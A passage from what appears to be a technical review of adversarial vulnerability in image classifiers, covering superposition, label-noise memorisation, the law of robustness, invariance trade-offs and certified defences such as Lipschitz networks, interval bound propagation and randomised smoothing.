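Suppose feature A points along (1, 0) and feature B along (0.6, 0.8), about 53° apart. The network reads the strength of A by projecting the layer's output onto A's direction. If B is present with strength 0.5 and A is absent, the reading for A is still 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, an error called interference. Ordinary images activate few features at a time, so a small negative bias can cancel most of the interference. But an attacker can activate many features at once. If one hundred features each overlap with A by 0.1, activating each with a strength of only 0.05 raises the reading for A by 0.5.

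Elhage and colleagues, in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), found that vulnerability to attack more than tripled as superposition formed in a small network. Gorton and Lewis, in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025), tested the link in both directions. They trained 30 small networks to compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and then reconstruct them, varying how often features were present. The networks store more features when each is present less often, because interference then does less harm. Vulnerability generally rose with the number of features per dimension, but it dipped where the networks stored features in opposite pairs.

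Training the small networks adversarially reduced the number of features per dimension. Interference was on average twice as strong in the ordinary networks as in the robust ones.

For ResNet18, an image classifier, Gorton and Lewis could test only the effect of robustness on superposition. They used sparse autoencoders, which try to reconstruct a layer's output from a small number of active features. Reconstruction was more accurate for adversarially trained networks, which they interpret as less superposition. PGD attacks also raised the average number of active features in the final stage from 126 to 351. But a robust network's layer outputs might be easier to reconstruct because the network uses fewer features, whether or not the features' directions overlap.

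Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, proposes that adversarial training removes non-robust features, leaving the network fewer to store. He gave a toy network 30 features with values up to 6 and 70 with values up to 0.2, and adversarial training dropped exactly the 70 weak ones. This was almost inevitable, because the attack budget was a tenth of the average input's length, or roughly 1, which is about five times the largest value a weak feature could have.

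In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2026, first released in October 2025), Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues studied how adversarial attacks transfer between small classifiers. They compressed seven classes into two dimensions and varied how often evidence for different classes appeared together. When the inputs were independent, networks with different random starting weights arranged their features differently, and 5% of attacks transferred. When the inputs appeared in linked pairs, 33% transferred. When a pattern linked all seven classes, the networks arranged their features in nearly the same way, and 98% transferred.

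In the same kind of task, all 1,000 attacks failed when the hidden layer had as many dimensions as classes. Any change that altered the prediction also altered the correct answer. Superposition was therefore enough to create adversarial examples in this setting, and removing it eliminated them.

The evidence from image classifiers is weaker. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 with a narrow layer before the output. They used the overlap between class directions to predict how an attack would change the scores of the classes it did not target. The correlation between prediction and result was 0.89 when the narrow layer had two dimensions for the ten classes, but only 0.16 when it had ten. Ordinary CIFAR-10 networks have hundreds of dimensions before the output and are still easy to fool, so overlap between classes there cannot be the main cause of their vulnerability.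 But strong weight decay can reduce the number of dimensions a network uses, and earlier layers may also store features in superposition. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary.

### Predictions and tests

The explanations in this section can all be true at once, but they lead to different predictions. Some of the predictions below are inferences from the simplest model of an explanation.

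| Account | Transfer between networks | More training data | Adversarial training | Tests so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-robust features | High if networks learn the same features | No help with ordinary training | Reduces reliance on fragile features | Ilyas and colleagues and Nakkiran support the transfer prediction; Crawford and colleagues support the one on adversarial training |
| Accuracy–robustness conflict | High, since accurate networks need the same weak inputs | Cannot remove the conflict | Lowers clean accuracy | Clean accuracy usually falls, but synthetic images recover much of it |
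| Too little data | Low between networks trained on separate data | Helps robust training | Works better on training images than on new ones | Photographs support the predictions on data and training, but transfer is higher than expected |
| Hard to compute | No clear prediction | No help without far more computing | Fails on the constructed task if it must be efficient | None on photographs |
| Bias of gradient training | High if networks learn the same clusters | No help if the clusters stay the same | May find the robust solution | Proofs for shallow networks; changing the activation or labels restores robustness |
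| Fixed network size | No clear prediction | Can make instability worse | Gains stability only by losing accuracy | None at the dataset sizes the theorem requires |
| Superposition | Rises as feature arrangements become more alike | No clear prediction | Reduces superposition | Toy networks support both predictions; ResNet18 supports the one on adversarial training indirectly |

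## How the failures affect one another

Memorisation and invariance both affect how easily an attacker can fool a network. A network that fits a wrong label misclassifies that image, and an attacker may be able to reach the same error by slightly changing a nearby image. Treating shifted or rotated copies of an image alike can move the boundary between classes closer to the image. The number of weights also matters, because a small network can fit noisy labels only if its output changes steeply.

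### Errors around wrong labels

A network that fits noisy training data exactly is wrong at every mislabelled training image, and usually in a small region around it. Belkin, Hsu and Mitra (2018) argue in *Overfitting or perfect fitting?* that these regions explain how a network can have both low test error and many adversarial examples. With enough data, the regions can be so small that a random test image almost never falls into one, even though every image has one nearby.

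Suppose 1,000 small balls cover the space of possible images, each training image is equally likely to fall in any of them, and 5% of labels are wrong. Each training example then has a 1 in 20,000 chance of landing in a given ball with a wrong label. With 200,000 examples, the expected number of balls without a wrong label is 1,000 × e^(−10), or about 0.05, so every ball almost certainly contains a mislabelled example.

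Belkin and colleagues proved that, for any distance, a large enough noisy dataset leaves an error within that distance of every possible input. The proof assumes that wrong labels can occur everywhere, and it doesn't specify how large the dataset must be. The result would explain the dense pockets of adversarial examples that Szegedy and colleagues hypothesised in 2013.

In *How benign is benign overfitting?*, Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020) tested the idea on a simple task. They made 4,000 training examples by adding random noise to one image of a handwritten 0 and one of a handwritten 1, and flipped a share η of the labels. They then measured the adversarial risk, the share of test inputs that an attacker can get misclassified.

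When the added noise was weak, the examples of each class were nearly identical, so the network could not fit the wrong labels, and its test error and adversarial risk both stayed low. When the noise was strong, the network used it to tell the examples apart and fitted every label. Over a range of η, test error then stayed close to zero while adversarial risk rose sharply. In the network's last hidden layer, most adversarial examples lay close to training examples with the same wrong label. Adversarial examples were much rarer early in training, before the network had fitted the wrong labels.

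A convolutional network trained on all of MNIST behaved similarly, with adversarial risk rising much faster than test error as the noise increased.

Adversarial training leaves some wrong labels unfitted. When Sanyal and colleagues gave random labels to 15% of MNIST's 60,000 training images, an ordinary network fitted all of them. An adversarially trained network failed to fit 997 training images, 994 of which had been relabelled. But about 8,100 labels must have been wrong, so it still fitted nearly nine in ten of the wrong labels.

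Adversarial training leaves rare but correctly labelled images unfitted. On CIFAR-10, training against ℓ2 perturbations of up to 1.0 lowered accuracy on clean training images from 99.98% to 86.03%, and on clean test images from 95.25% to 81.62%. The training images that adversarially trained networks misclassified tended to have high memorisation scores. If Feldman is right that memorising rare images helps with similar test images, failing to fit them accounts for part of the lost test accuracy.

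### How much data the theorem needs

Paleka and Sanyal (2022) worked out a dataset size in *A Law of Adversarial Risk, Interpolation, and Label Noise*. Choose any region of image space, and let μ be the share of images that it contains. Its covering number N is the smallest number of balls of radius ε/2 that cover it, where ε is the perturbation budget. If the number of training examples is at least

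(8N / μη) · ln(2N/δ),

then with probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier that interpolates them has an adversarial risk of at least μ/4. In the example with 1,000 balls and 5% wrong labels, about two million examples guarantee a risk of 25% with 99% confidence.

The theorem holds for any network and any training method, but real image spaces need far more than 1,000 balls. For MNIST's 784 pixels and an ℓ∞ budget of 0.2, Paleka and Sanyal estimate that the theorem requires about 10⁷⁸⁴ examples. Counting the cubes exactly gives 5⁷⁸⁴, or about 10⁵⁴⁸, which is still far more than any dataset could contain. Yet experiments had already shown the effect with 50,000 images.

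Far fewer balls would cover real images if the images occupied few enough dimensions, but for the theorem to match results on CIFAR-10, that number would have to be absurdly low for photographs. Paleka and Sanyal compared how much noise produced the same adversarial risk at two budgets. When the budget was four times as large, the same risk took only a seventh of the noise. In k dimensions, the theorem would predict a factor of about 4^k, so k would have to be less than 2.

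### Why the space between training images matters

No one can prove a much better theorem of the same generality, because Paleka and Sanyal give a counterexample in which the inputs are spread evenly over a sphere in d dimensions. Training points on such a sphere are far apart, so a classifier can be correct everywhere except in a tiny ball around each mislabelled training point. A new point will almost never be close enough for an attacker to move it into one of these balls.

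This classifier fits about 1.01^d noisy examples, or about 19 trillion for d = 3,072, and its adversarial risk tends to zero as d grows. Interpolating wrong labels therefore doesn't by itself make a classifier fragile at realistic dataset sizes. If real networks become fragile with only 50,000 examples, the reason must lie partly in the data or in the networks' inductive bias, which determines how they behave between training images.

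Paleka and Sanyal use a simple example to show how inductive bias could matter. Points lie along a horizontal line in a plane, and a few are mislabelled. One classifier changes its answer only in a tiny interval around each wrong label and is hard to attack. The other makes errors in T-shaped regions, each with a narrow stem on the line and a wide bar just above it. Its test error is also low, because only the stems touch the data, but an attacker can move any point beneath a bar up into it. Paleka and Sanyal suspect that trained networks behave more like the second classifier, because a network's output varies more smoothly away from the data. They conjecture that networks with one hidden layer become vulnerable with a moderate number of noisy examples.

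The effect of label noise on robustness also depends on the kind of noise. In a version of CIFAR-10 labelled by people, about 9% of the labels are wrong. A ResNet34 that fitted these labels was almost as robust as one trained on the original labels, whereas random errors at the same rate reduced robustness more. The images that people mislabelled had above-average memorisation scores, so they probably have few close neighbours that an attacker could perturb to reach them. Label noise is therefore unlikely to be the main cause of adversarial examples in practice, and Sanyal and colleagues point out that removing wrong labels does not make a network robust.

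### The law of robustness

The classifier on the sphere needs many parameters, because it has to store the position of every wrong label. Bubeck and Sellke (2021) proved a general version of this requirement in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*. Suppose a network with p weights fits n noisy examples in d dimensions, with an error below the noise level. Leaving out constants and logarithms,

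Lipschitz constant ≥ √(nd/p).

Their argument is simplest for labels that are random choices of +1 and −1:

1. Fix one function with Lipschitz constant K before drawing the data. In high dimension, such a function is nearly constant on most inputs. It can return +1 often or −1 often, but not both, so the rarer answer has a probability of at most about e^(−d/K²).
2. To fit all n labels, the function must give its rarer answer on about half of the examples. The probability of this is at most about e^(−nd/K²).
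3. A network with p weights can represent about e^p noticeably different functions. The probability that any of them fits is therefore at most about e^(p − nd/K²).
4. This is negligible unless p is at least nd/K², which rearranges to the law.

For CIFAR-10, nd is 50,000 training images × 3,072 values per image, or about 154 million. If the images are rescaled to a length of about 1, a network with 50,000 weights needs a Lipschitz constant of at least about 55 to fit noisy labels. The small Inception network, with 1.65 million weights, needs at least about 10. The bound falls to 1 only at about 154 million weights.

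The law cannot be improved much, because on a sphere a function with n(d + 1) parameters can smoothly fit any labels for n training examples. It places a bump of fixed width at each example, and each bump needs d numbers for its position and one for its label. For convolutional networks, Bubeck and Sellke count each shared weight once. They also show that training a large network and then compressing it into a small one doesn't avoid the law, unless the original network is exponentially large. Stopping training before the network fits the noise avoids the law.

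A large network can still be fragile. Simone Bombari and colleagues showed in 2023 that one simple model, which trains only the last layer on random features, remains non-robust at any size. The universal law of robustness gives the minimum size a network needs to fit its training data smoothly, but it does not establish whether gradient descent will find a smooth fit.

### Assumptions and later extensions

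The proof assumes that the labels are noisy, the weights are limited in size and the network's output varies smoothly with its weights. It also assumes that the inputs satisfy isoperimetry, meaning that every function with Lipschitz constant K stays within about K/√d of its average on most inputs. Evenly spread points on a sphere and Gaussian noise both satisfy this. The proof also covers mixtures of a limited number of such distributions, even when the mixture does not satisfy isoperimetry.

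Photographs probably do not satisfy the law's assumption with d equal to the number of pixel values, because most of their variation lies in a few directions. Bubeck and Sellke hope that the law still holds with a smaller effective dimension. Salvatore and colleagues estimated that natural images of one CIFAR-10 class have a dimension of about 10 to 20. If 20 is the right number, the threshold falls from 154 million weights to one million, which the small Inception network exceeds.

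Dropping the isoperimetry assumption entirely makes the law much weaker. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) proves a bound of about √(n/p) for inputs in any bounded region, so one weight per training example is enough to lower the bound to about 1. A second bound is independent of the number of weights but grows only as n^(1/d), which is 1.004 for CIFAR-10.

In *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates*, Peter (2026) takes a middle course, allowing distributions in which large deviations are more common than in a Gaussian. The original bound still holds if the number of weights p, multiplied by a logarithmic factor, is at most 61 times the number of examples. His guarantee weakens for larger networks, and he shows that this is unavoidable for some distributions. On CIFAR-10, a network with nd weights has 3,072 weights per example, so his full-strength bound does not cover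 the networks that might be smooth.

Peter also describes work by Shmalo from July 2026 that nearly settles the original conjecture about two-layer networks. It proves the law up to one logarithmic factor for Gaussian inputs, without limiting the size of the weights, and covers ReLU.

### Evidence on network size

Bubeck and Sellke tested the law against Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained networks on MNIST, in a comparison they called "highly speculative". Robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to 90% at roughly 200,000 weights and reached 95% at about three million. With an effective dimension between 15 and 150, the law predicts a threshold of one to ten million weights. This is closer to the observed results than the classical rule of one weight per example, but the tenfold range in the assumed dimension makes it easier for the prediction to fit.

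Bubeck and Sellke predicted that robust networks for ImageNet would need 10 to 100 billion weights, when the largest robustly trained ones had between 100 million and one billion. Their calculation uses 14 million images and an effective dimension of roughly 2,000. The usual training set has little more than one million images, and they also cite an estimate of about 40 for ImageNet's dimension. Those figures would put the threshold at about 50 million weights, which existing networks had already passed.

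In experiments such as Bartoldson and colleagues', adversarial training works better with larger networks. This is only indirect evidence for the law, because robust accuracy measures a network's behaviour near test images, while the Lipschitz constant depends on the network's steepest slope anywhere.

### When shift invariance moves the boundary closer

Singla, Ge and colleagues (2021) give a simple example of a conflict between invariance and robustness in *Shift Invariance Can Reduce Adversarial Robustness*. Each image has d pixels, all grey (0) except one, and a classifier has to say whether that pixel is white (+1) or black (−1).

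If the pixel is always in the same place, the classifier can read it directly, and an attacker must change it by 1 to reach the decision boundary. A linear classifier that gives the same output for every shift of an image must weight all d pixels equally, so its output depends only on their sum. An attacker can bring that sum from 1 to 0 by lowering every pixel by 1/d, a change with an ℓ2 length of √d × 1/d = 1/√d. This length is 0.036 for a 28-by-28 image and 0.0045 for a 224-by-224 image.

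Singla and colleagues proved that any shift-invariant linear classifier can separate classes only by the sum of their pixels. They also proved that, in this example, an infinitely wide convolutional network with one hidden layer and global average pooling learns the same boundary. In ordinary trained networks, the distance to the boundary was close to the predicted values, at about 1 for fully connected networks and about 1/√d for shift-invariant ones.

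A classifier can be shift-invariant without this loss. Shifts also leave the sum of the largest and smallest pixel values unchanged, and this sum is +1 for the white pixel and −1 for the black one. The smallest successful attack lowers the white pixel and one other pixel by ½ each, a change of length 0.71 at any image size. The fragile networks in the example are shift-invariant, but they also learned a linear rule.

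In tests on real data, as in the example, networks that were more shift-invariant were less robust to adversarial attacks. On MNIST, Singla and colleagues varied only the padding around the image and kept the rest of the network fixed. As the share of predictions that stayed the same under random shifts rose from 18% to 98%, robustness to PGD attacks fell. On ImageNet, AlexNet and vision transformers were less shift-invariant than ResNets and more robust. The MNIST test is better evidence, because the ImageNet architectures differ in many other ways.

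Shift invariance can also increase robustness. When Singla and colleagues built two classes out of waves of different frequencies, with 50 examples per class, an attacker needed an average ℓ2 change of 0.272 to fool the convolutional network and 0.129 to fool the fully connected one. With random patterns at right angles to one another, the convolutional network was easier to fool, needing a change of 0.033 compared with 0.113 for the fully connected one. Every shift of a wave is a combination of the same sine and cosine, so shifting it adds no new directions to the data. Shifts of a random pattern spread in every direction and can bring the classes closer together.

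### Rotation against pixel robustness

In *Can we have it all?*, Kamath, Deshpande and colleagues (2021) looked for a similar conflict with rotation. The table gives VGG16's percentage accuracy on CIFAR-10, with rotations of up to ±180° and a PGD attack at 8/255.

| Training | Unaltered images | Random rotation | PGD attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 92.9 | 34.0 | 0.1 |
| Rotated images | 85.0 | 83.8 | 0.0 |
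| Adversarial | 80.1 | 33.1 | 44.9 |
| Adversarial, on rotated images | 54.6 | 53.7 | 32.8 |
| Rotated images, then both with rising difficulty | 66.6 | 63.0 | 37.2 |

Adversarial training alone hardly changed accuracy on rotated images. But when one network had to handle both rotations and adversarial perturbations, it performed worse, with every figure in the fourth row well below the best in its column. Training for one goal after the other did not help, because the network forgot the first. Gradually increasing the range of rotations and the size of the perturbations, as in the last row, improved on the fourth row by 4 to 12 points, so part of the apparent conflict came from the training method.

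Kamath and colleagues also proved a trade-off for a constructed distribution like that of Tsipras and colleagues, with one strong input that is right with probability p and many weak ones. If a is accuracy under attack and s is accuracy after a random transformation, their bound amounts to

a + s(1 − p)/p ≤ 1.

Both accuracies can equal p, so the bound only stops them from both exceeding it. For p = 0.95, that is hardly a conflict.

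*Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019) proves a stronger conflict between resisting small shifts and resisting small changes in pixel values, in another constructed task where the attacker chooses the shift. The strong input occupies one pixel, which a small shift can move to any of 49 positions. A network that relies on this pixel resists small changes in value, but an attacker can shift the pixel to hide it among the others. Ignoring all 49 positions protects the network from these shifts but leaves it with weak inputs, which small changes in value can reverse.

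Building rotation equivariance into a network does not necessarily reduce its robustness. Dumont, Maggio and Montalvo (2018) report in *Robustness of Rotation-Equivariant Networks to Adversarial Perturbations* that equivariant networks resisted geometric attacks much better than standard ones. *Bridging Symmetry and Robustness* (2025) reports that networks combining rotation- and scale-equivariant layers had higher adversarial accuracy without adversarial training. These results are compatible with invariance reducing robustness, because an equivariant network need not be invariant.

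### Ignoring changes that matter

A network can also be invariant to changes that alter an image's true class. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) demonstrated this in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* with a network that loses no information. The network turns an image into a list of as many numbers as the image contains, uses the first 1,000 as ImageNet class scores and ignores the rest. Its error rate of 29.5% is close to the 28.7% of VGG19, a standard network.

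"Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability" used a reversible network to compute an image from the class scores of one image and the outputs of another that the classification ignores. The result looked like the second image but had exactly the class scores of the first. A gradient search produced similar pairs for an ordinary ResNet152. The images in each pair differ by far more than the usual perturbation budgets allow, so standard robustness tests would not include them.

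Jacobsen and colleagues blame the usual training loss, which rewards a network for finding enough evidence to predict the label but not for using all of it. If shape and texture each identify every training image, a network can ignore shape without increasing its training loss. They propose adding a loss term that penalises the network when the class can still be predicted from the numbers it ignores.

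Adversarial training can make excessive invariance worse. It trains a network to give the same answer for every change within the perturbation budget, even one that turns the image into another class. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) reports that networks trained in this way were more vulnerable to such changes than undefended ones. Standard robust accuracy counts the unchanged answer as correct in these cases, so a network can raise its score by making this error.

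### Theorems, measurements and constructed cases

The evidence for these links differs in kind.

| Link | General theorem | Measured on trained networks | Shown only in constructed cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitting wrong labels creates adversarial examples | Yes, but only for enormous datasets | Yes, on MNIST and CIFAR-10 | Inductive bias as the reason that small datasets are enough |
| Fitting noise smoothly needs many weights | Yes, for isoperimetric data and mixtures of it | Only indirectly, through robust accuracy | A smooth fit with about nd weights |
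| Shift invariance reduces robustness | Only a limit on linear classifiers | Yes, most clearly on MNIST | The 1/√d loss, and cases where invariance helps |
| Rotation and pixel robustness conflict | No | Yes, though better training reduces the cost | Proofs that a network cannot fully have both |
| Pixel robustness makes networks ignore changes of class | No | Yes | None |

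## Certified guarantees against perturbations

A certificate for a trained network and a given image is a radius within which provably no perturbation of that image can change the network's answer. In *Lipschitz Thinking*, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) stress that a certificate guarantees a stable answer, not a correct one, so a network that is confidently wrong can have a large certificate. Certified accuracy therefore counts only the test images that the network classifies correctly and whose certificates cover the whole perturbation budget.

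Surviving an attack is weaker evidence of robustness than a certificate, because a better attack may still succeed. If a network classifies 70% of test inputs correctly under attack, and certificates guarantee correct answers for 60%, its true robust accuracy lies between 60% and 70%.

A certificate also differs from a generalisation bound, which limits the average error on new images but guarantees nothing about any particular one. A certificate applies only to one image and all its close neighbours. A deployed system can compute a certificate for each image it receives, but estimating how often those certificates will be large enough to be useful requires a test set.

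### Dividing the margin by the Lipschitz constant

Suppose the list of class scores has an ℓ2 Lipschitz constant of at most L, so a perturbation of length r moves the scores by at most Lr. The most efficient way to close the gap between the top two scores is to lower one and raise the other equally, which closes √2 of the gap for each unit of movement. The answer therefore cannot change within

radius = margin / (√2 · L).

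If the top two scores are 3.0 and 1.6, the margin is 1.4. The radius is 0.99 if L is 1 and 0.099 if L is 10.

The product of the layers' constants, the upper bound on L given earlier, can be far too high. Suppose one layer doubles the first input and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse, with a ReLU in between. Each layer has a constant of 2, so the product is 4. But the second layer undoes the first for positive inputs, so the true constant is 1. For ten such pairs, the product is 4¹⁰, which makes the certificate about a million times too small. The product is correct only if each layer stretches most in the direction that the previous layer stretched most.

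*A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025) gives upper bounds on the Lipschitz constant of about 10 for an MNIST network and between 52,000 and 196,000 for versions of ResNet-18 on ImageNet. Even with the lowest ImageNet bound, a margin of 10 certifies a radius of only about 0.0001.

Designers avoid this problem by building layers from orthogonal matrices, which preserve the length of every vector. Each layer then has a Lipschitz constant of exactly 1, so the product of the constants is also 1. A penalty during training can make the weights only approximately orthogonal. Other methods compute orthogonal weights from unconstrained parameters, or use training steps that keep the weights orthogonal.

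Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) use steps of this last kind in *LipNeXt*. They also prove that a single-channel convolution with stride 1 and circular padding preserves all distances only if it just shifts the image and possibly reverses its sign. LipNeXt therefore has no learned convolutions and instead combines information from neighbouring positions by shifting some of its channels.

A small Lipschitz constant is useful only if the margins are large, so training has to reward large margins. Brau and colleagues compare two networks on one CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary ResNet-56 had a margin of 10.2, but a perturbation of size about 0.07 was enough to reduce it to zero. A network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 had a certified radius of about 0.24, meaning that no perturbation smaller than that could change its prediction.

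Software errors can invalidate a certificate. A common method for computing a layer's norm approaches the true value from below, so stopping it early makes the Lipschitz bound L too small and the certified radius too large. Brau and colleagues describe how Tobler and colleagues exploited flaws in the code of GloRo, a published certifier. In one demonstration, GloRo certified 98.42% of MNIST's test digits at an ℓ2 radius of 1.58, although more than 98.42% of attacks within that radius succeeded.

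### Pushing a box through the network

Under an ℓ∞ budget, the images an attacker can reach form a box. Interval bound propagation computes a box that contains every possible output of each layer in turn. For a layer Wx + b and a box with centre μ and half-width r, the new box has

centre Wμ + b and half-width |W|r,

where |W| is W with every weight made positive. For a ReLU, one applies the function to both ends of each interval. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) describes how certifiers use such boxes to bound the differences between class scores, since only those differences determine the answer.

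Consider a network with two inputs, each between −1 and 1, and two hidden neurons:

h₁ = max{0, x₁ + x₂},  h₂ = max{0, x₁ − x₂}.

Suppose the correct class wins by 2.5 − h₁ − h₂. A certificate then requires a proof that h₁ + h₂ stays below 2.5.

- **Intervals.** Both x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ lie between −2 and 2, so each neuron's output lies between 0 and 2, and the total is at most 4. This is too loose because h₁ reaches 2 only when x₂ = 1, and h₂ only when x₂ = −1. Treating the two neurons separately ignores the conflict.
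- **Linear bounds.** For z between −2 and 2, max{0, z} never exceeds z/2 + 1. Adding this bound for both neurons gives x₁ + 2, because x₂ cancels. The total is therefore at most 3. The remaining looseness comes from replacing the bent ReLU with a straight line.
- **Splitting cases.** If x₁ + x₂ is negative, h₁ is 0 and the total is at most 2. The same holds if x₁ − x₂ is negative. If neither is negative, the total is (x₁ + x₂) + (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₁, which is again at most 2. The margin is therefore at least 0.5, and the certificate holds.

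A neuron needs splitting only if its input can be either positive or negative within the box. With k such neurons, there can be up to 2ᵏ cases. Complete verifiers use branch and bound to examine fewer of them. They compute linear bounds for the whole box, split on one neuron if the bounds are inconclusive, and discard each case as soon as its bounds are conclusive. Given enough time, a complete verifier either proves that the box contains no adversarial example or finds one. But the problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks, so in the worst case the time may grow exponentially with the size of the network.

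Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe the current state of the field in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch and bound and runs on graphics processors. The largest network in the competition was a VGG-16 with 138 million parameters, but parameter count is a poor measure of difficulty, because some of the VGG-16 tasks let the attacker change only one pixel. The two vision transformers had only two and three layers, and their tasks used a perturbation budget of 1/255.

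Ladner and colleagues also describe a more demanding test on six convolutional networks with a seven-layer design, trained to be certifiable. α,β-CROWN had up to 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 tasks and left 5% undecided. For a wider version of the network on CIFAR-10, with a perturbation budget of 2/255, it left 14% undecided.

Verifiers also make mistakes. In the main part of the competition, eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked the required counterexample, and α,β-CROWN gave one such answer.

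### Voting over noisy copies

Randomised smoothing doesn't need to analyse the network's layers, so it works for networks of any size. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) build a smoothed classifier g from any classifier f, and certify g rather than f. To classify an image, g repeatedly adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value and returns the class that f chooses most often.

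The radius follows in four steps:

1. Suppose f answers "cat" on noisy copies of an image with probability p, where p is above ½. An attacker moves the image by δ, which moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ.
2. Of all classifiers that answer "cat" with probability p on the original cloud, find the one that does so least often on the moved cloud. It has a flat boundary at right angles to δ, at a distance of σΦ⁻¹(p) from the original image. Here Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse.
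3. The attacker's move brings the centre of the cloud closer to this boundary by ‖δ‖₂. The probability of "cat" falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂/σ).
4. "Cat" still wins as long as this is above ½, which means ‖δ‖₂ < σΦ⁻¹(p).

For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is 1.28 and the radius is 0.64. At worst, a perturbation of length 0.3 lowers the probability of "cat" to 0.75, and one of length 0.64 lowers it to 0.5. Cohen and colleagues prove that nobody can certify a larger radius from p alone, because the classifier in step 2 would fail just beyond it.

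Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so it has to be estimated. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies to pick the likely class and 100,000 more to find a lower limit for p that holds with 99.9% confidence. If the network classifies 90% of those 100,000 copies as "cat", the lower limit is about 0.897 and the radius at σ = 0.5 falls only slightly, to 0.63. Larger radii require many more copies. Even if the network classifies every copy as "cat", the certified radius at the same σ is only 1.23 with 1,000 copies and 1.91 with 100,000.

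When no class clearly wins the vote, g abstains. On ImageNet with σ = 0.25, it abstained on 12% of images when it used 100 noisy copies of each image, and on 1% when it used 10,000. An attacker can force g to abstain, without breaking the guarantee, by perturbing an image until the vote is nearly tied.

Certifying one ImageNet image took 110 seconds on a 2019 graphics card, while a prediction without a certificate took 0.15 seconds using 100 noisy copies of the image. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) replaces much of the sampling with a calculation on a locally linear version of the network and reports nearly ten times faster certification.

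A low noise level σ cannot certify large radii, while a high one hides detail and lowers accuracy at small radii. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) avoids this trade-off by choosing σ separately for each image. It proves that the guarantee still holds if σ is constant throughout the certified region, and uses a second smoothed network to certify that σ is constant there. This adds about 60% to the computation at prediction time.

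### Why smoothing struggles with ℓ∞ budgets

Smoothing needs an ℓ2 radius of 1.74 to cover the usual CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, because the largest change within that budget has an ℓ2 length of 1.74. For a fixed ℓ∞ budget, the required radius grows as √n, where n is the number of values in the image. A radius of 0.64 covers ℓ∞ changes of only about 2.9/255 on CIFAR-10 and 0.4/255 on ImageNet.

*GSmooth* (2022) cites analyses by Hayes and by Yang and colleagues showing that smoothing suffers from the "curse of dimensionality" for the ℓ∞ norm. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes other kinds of noise that certify regions of different shapes, so the round ball comes from using symmetric Gaussian noise. But changing the shape of the noise does not by itself remove the problem in high dimensions.

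Higher resolution alone need not make certification harder. Averaging each 4-by-4 block of a 224-by-224 image gives a 56-by-56 image with a quarter of the noise standard deviation, so the larger image can tolerate four times as much noise. Cohen and colleagues argue that the certified radius can therefore grow in proportion to √n. But this growth only keeps the certified ℓ∞ change constant, and that change is already small.

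### Rotations, scalings and deformations

Even a small rotation can be a very large ℓ2 change, so ordinary smoothing cannot certify it. *TSS* (transformation-specific smoothing, 2020) adapts the noise to the transformation. For rotations, the classifier rotates the image by many random angles and takes a vote. If two successive rotations were exactly equal to one rotation by the sum of their angles, an attacker's rotation would only shift the distribution of angles, and the earlier proof would apply in one dimension. With a standard deviation of 10° and p = 0.9, it would certify every rotation of up to 12.8° in either direction, regardless of the number of pixels.

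Successive scaling factors multiply, so the noise is added to the logarithm of the factor. For example, enlarging an image by 10% and then by 20% enlarges it by 32% overall, and log 1.1 + log 1.2 = log 1.32.

On a pixel grid, however, the transformations do not combine exactly. In *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing*, Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2020) identify interpolation and rounding as the main obstacle. For example, shifting the row 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 right by half a pixel, by averaging neighbouring values, gives 0, 0, ½, ½, 0. A second half-pixel shift gives 0, 0, ¼, ½, ¼, whereas a single shift by a whole pixel gives 0, 0, 0, 1, 0. The two rows should be identical but are 0.61 apart in ℓ2 distance. The same kind of error occurs when an attacker rotates a photograph and the classifier then rotates it again.

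A certifier must therefore allow for the interpolation error. Fischer and colleagues bound it either statistically or by computing which original images could have produced the rotated one. A certifier can also check a fine grid of angles and add pixel noise. If every rotated image is within ℓ2 distance 0.3 of an image on the grid, and every grid image has a certified pixel radius above 0.3 for the same class, the certificate covers all the angles in between.

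DeformRS, which *Invariance-Aware Randomized Smoothing Certificates* (2022) lists among the methods of this kind, extends smoothing to deformations. One can describe a smooth displacement τ with a few coefficients and add the noise to them. The deformations in Petrini and colleagues' main comparison have four waves in each direction, so eight numbers are enough, whereas displacing every pixel of a CIFAR-10 image separately would take 2,048.

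Deformations have a further problem that no interpolation method can solve. Applying τ₁ and then τ₂ to an image x gives

x(u − τ₂(u) − τ₁(u − τ₂(u))),

while adding the two displacements gives x(u − τ₂(u) − τ₁(u)). They differ because the second deformation changes where the first one acts. A certificate for noisy coefficients therefore covers an attacker who changes the coefficients before the image is resampled once. Covering a photograph that arrives already deformed requires an additional bound on the difference. Where such certificates do hold, they cover the predicted class, whereas the scattering bounds only limit how far the representation moves.

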